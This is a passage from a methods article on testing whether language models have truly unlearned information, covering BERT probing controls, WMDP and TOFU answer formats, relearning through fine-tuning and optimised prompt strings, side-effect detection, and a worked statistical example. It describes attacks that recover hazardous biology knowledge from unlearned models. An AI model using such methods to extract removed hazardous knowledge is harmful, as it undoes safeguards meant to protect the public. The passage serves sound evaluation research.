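| Information removed | Old method | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number |
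|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.74% | 4.67% | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| Detailed word classes | 14.60% | 4.86% | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| Broad word classes | 72.95% | 90.21% | 86.87% | 94.05% |

With the old method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses the information. Mean projection does provide such evidence, because random removals did little damage. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that the effects of random removals vary so much that a single one can mislead, so a test needs more than one.

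Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed information back to BERT as explicit labels and retrained its later layers. If accuracy recovers, the removal probably erased little else. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, whereas Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored it to 96.75% after mean projection.

For unlearning, a comparable control is to run the same method for the same number of steps on an unrelated subject, using another copy of the original model, then give both models the same test. Any drop in score they share isn't specific to the subject the developer wanted to remove.

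### Letters, texts and free answers

A multiple-choice score reflects both knowledge and shortcuts, so researchers should also give the altered model an options-only test and a cloze test, as in the work on filtered biology models. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that results depend heavily on how researchers read off the answer. Researchers can show the model the question with its four options and take the letter to which it assigns the highest probability, or they can score each answer's text separately, as a cloze test does.

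Feng and colleagues took a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and put an optimised string of tokens in front of each question. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 53.9% when they scored the answer's letter and 26.3% when they scored its text. A tester would conclude from the first score that the knowledge had survived, but from the second that it was gone. The gap probably overstates the effect of unlearning, because intact models also score lower on text. A fair comparison needs the intact model's score in both formats.

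The choice of task can reverse the ranking of two methods. Feng and colleagues measured the shortest added string that would make the model give the right answer. RMU and NPO both made the right answer slightly harder to elicit when the model had to choose among the four answer letters, and much harder when the right letter had to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU made it harder to elicit on the biology and cybersecurity questions, but NPO tended to make it easier than in the intact model.

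Researchers should also read many free-form answers to each question and sort them into correct answers, related but wrong answers, refusals, nonsense, and answers that start wrong but recover.

Automatic measures are often bad at this sorting. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that word overlap can be high for a false answer, because most of a TOFU answer restates the question and only a few words contain the fact. Checking only the start of an answer is no better. When Peleg and colleagues asked several unlearned models about a 2007 episode in Britney Spears's life, one that had learned to reply "No idea" instead wrote "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" and kept repeating it. A check of only the first word might have counted this as a refusal.

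### Looking for other routes

If the claim names a component, researchers have to repeat the search for important components after the removal, because a backup can look irrelevant in the intact model, as the ablations of GPT-2 small showed. When Gong and colleagues added the heads from their second search to the model's name circuit, a measure of how much the circuit was missing fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

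If the claim is about knowledge, the questions should vary in language, script and wording, and some should leave out the name used in the forget set. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as known if the model answers any variant correctly. This is sensible when a single leak would do harm, but more variants also mean more lucky guesses. The never-learned model should therefore answer every variant too, and the facts it guesses correctly should be subtracted from the count.

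It also helps to give the model a passage that contains the answer. If it answers correctly only with the passage, it can still read about the subject, so its failure without the passage is better evidence that the knowledge is missing. If it fails even with the passage, it may be refusing or broken, so its low score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of what it knows.

### Tests that teach the model

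Further training is one of the strongest ways to look for hidden knowledge, but it can also teach the model new knowledge. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it couldn't have known the authors, but it still got significantly better at the questions it hadn't seen. Feng and colleagues attribute this to misleading patterns in the data. Some of the gain could also be real learning if the same authors appeared in both the training and test questions, since each author has ten questions.

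An optimised prompt might teach the model as well. In earlier work by other researchers, a string of 100 tokens had raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compare how much information the string can hold with how much the right answers require:

- The string: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits
- The answers: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

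By this calculation, the string has enough capacity to hold the answers. But the search that produced it used fewer than ten questions, so the answers to the others almost certainly came from the model.

Their next experiment is more convincing. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B until it had memorised the biology questions, then used it with seven questions to optimise a string. That string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have carried some of the memorised answers or helped the model use shortcuts or knowledge it already had. Optimising a string on the original model would have helped distinguish these explanations. The original model had unlearned nothing, so a 14-point rise in an unlearned model after such an attack doesn't prove that unlearning had hidden anything.

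Feng and colleagues conclude from this that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible and should cover the ways people will use the model. They recommend limiting how much information an attack may add and publishing that limit, along with results for several answer formats. If a model still reproduces a memorised text, they would conclude that the unlearning failed, but they would draw no conclusion if it doesn't.

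Deeb and Roger's test largely meets the first principle, because learning the training facts doesn't teach a model the test facts. They checked this on a model that had never learned either. Sometimes even very little training is informative. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model whose biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on just five examples from the retain set, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can't teach much biology, and always choosing the longest option would score well below 62.4%.

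Further training may fail to bring knowledge back because of the format or settings used. Feng and colleagues found that models tended to relearn from fewer examples when the new training had the same format as the unlearning. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had designed to resist further training. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as when they trained the original model. A developer who reports a failed recovery should list the formats and settings tried.

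### Looking for damage elsewhere

A model that has become worse at everything will also fail on the forget set. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) therefore checks whether the model's results on the forgotten records moved towards a retrained model's results without a comparable change in its results on the retained records.

Peleg and colleagues test for damage at graded distances from the removed subject. For the Challenger disaster, their questions cover 16 levels, from other facts about the same shuttle to distant topics. They also ask questions with the same sentence structure, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and questions that share a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep. The damage was uneven, which a single average would not show. After GradDiff with the narrower training data, accuracy fell from 86% to 64% on general knowledge, from 36% to 6% on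 questions with the same structure, and from 70% to 42% on questions with a shared word.

All these tests look for damage that someone expected. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to find changes that nobody thought to test for:

1. They sort a large set of prompts into groups by topic, and the intact and altered models both answer the same prompts.
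2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes in plain words how the two models differ.
3. Another language model gets this description and a single answer to a prompt that played no part in writing it. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models. With 200 descriptions, some would pass by luck, so a correction (the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure) aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of those that pass.

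Each description gets an AUC, the probability that its scores correctly order a random pair of answers, one from each model. Guessing gives 0.5. To check the method, Pope and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, such as one with a particular political view. At least one description identified the persona in every run, but these were large changes, with an average AUC of 0.94.

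They then compared Llama 2 7B with the version that other researchers had made to unlearn Harry Potter. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Passed | AUC, same topic | AUC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values and personality | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unfinished texts about people and groups | 50 | 10.0 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| Common misconceptions | 15 | 0.67 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

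A common theme in the descriptions that passed is that the unlearned model, when completing a text about a person, more often left a blank, repeated the prompt, gave the person the wrong role or wrote something vague. This fits the unlearning method, WHP, which trains on generic continuations. The behavior seems to have spread to texts about people unconnected to the books.

The signal is weak, however. An AUC of 0.588 means the scores order about 59 out of 100 pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50. The highest AUC for any description was 0.644. The averages include only descriptions that passed, so they are somewhat too high. On other topics, the same descriptions did little better than chance. For comparison, training a Llama model on another model's reasoning produced 108 passing descriptions out of 135 on the values prompts, with an average AUC of 0.740.

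The zero for values and personality suggests that the method doesn't readily produce false differences, but the unlearned model may still behave abnormally on those prompts. A fault that appears in one answer out of 200 will usually be missing from the 20 pairs that the first language model is given, and a small change may not pass the statistical test. A run like this costs around $18, at about nine cents per description, which makes it a cheap addition to targeted tests. It can't replace them. Ko and colleagues found far worse failures in other unlearned models by searching for them directly.

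### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer makes a model unlearn a branch of virology, and its accuracy on 500 four-option questions falls from 70% to 40%. Guessing would give 25% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points, so lucky guessing doesn't explain the 15 points above that.

The developer then hides the questions and shows the altered model only the options. Suppose it scores 38%. The full test and the options-only test use the same 500 questions, so the standard error of the difference depends on the questions where the two results disagree:

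standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)² / 500) / 500

Here a is the number of questions the model gets right only when the question text is included, and b is the number it gets right only when the text is left out. If a is 50 and b is 40, the difference is 2 points with a standard error of 1.9. The model has almost nothing left beyond shortcuts in this format, although the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 6 points. The ability behind the 30 lost points may be hidden rather than gone, so the developer should next read free-form answers and try further training.

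Now suppose the options-only score is 25%. With a at 130 and b at 55, the difference is 15 points with a standard error of 2.6. Shortcuts in the options don't seem to explain the remaining score, which leaves about 15 points unexplained. Before looking for leftover knowledge, the developer should also give the intact model the options-only test. If the intact model scores 45%, the altered model may be failing that test because the question is missing, and it may still use the shortcuts when the question is present.

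If the intact model also scores about 25%, these tests would help to explain the remaining 15 points and the 30 that disappeared:

| Next test | Possible result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the 500 questions to a model that never learned the subject | It scores 39% | General biology accounts for nearly all of the 15 points |
| The same test | It scores 26%, and the altered model's free-form answers contain the right facts | The unlearning left some of the knowledge in place |
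| Use the same method to unlearn an unrelated subject | The virology score falls from 70% to 60% | About a third of the 30-point drop is general damage |
| Train on 400 of the facts and test on the other 100 | The altered model reaches 65%, and one that never learned the subject reaches 30% | The unlearning hid most of what the model had lost |

With only 100 questions in the last test, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. A gap of 35 points is far too large to be chance, but a gap of 8 points could be. If the gap is that small, the developer should repeat the training with a different 100 facts held back each time, until every fact has been used as a test question.
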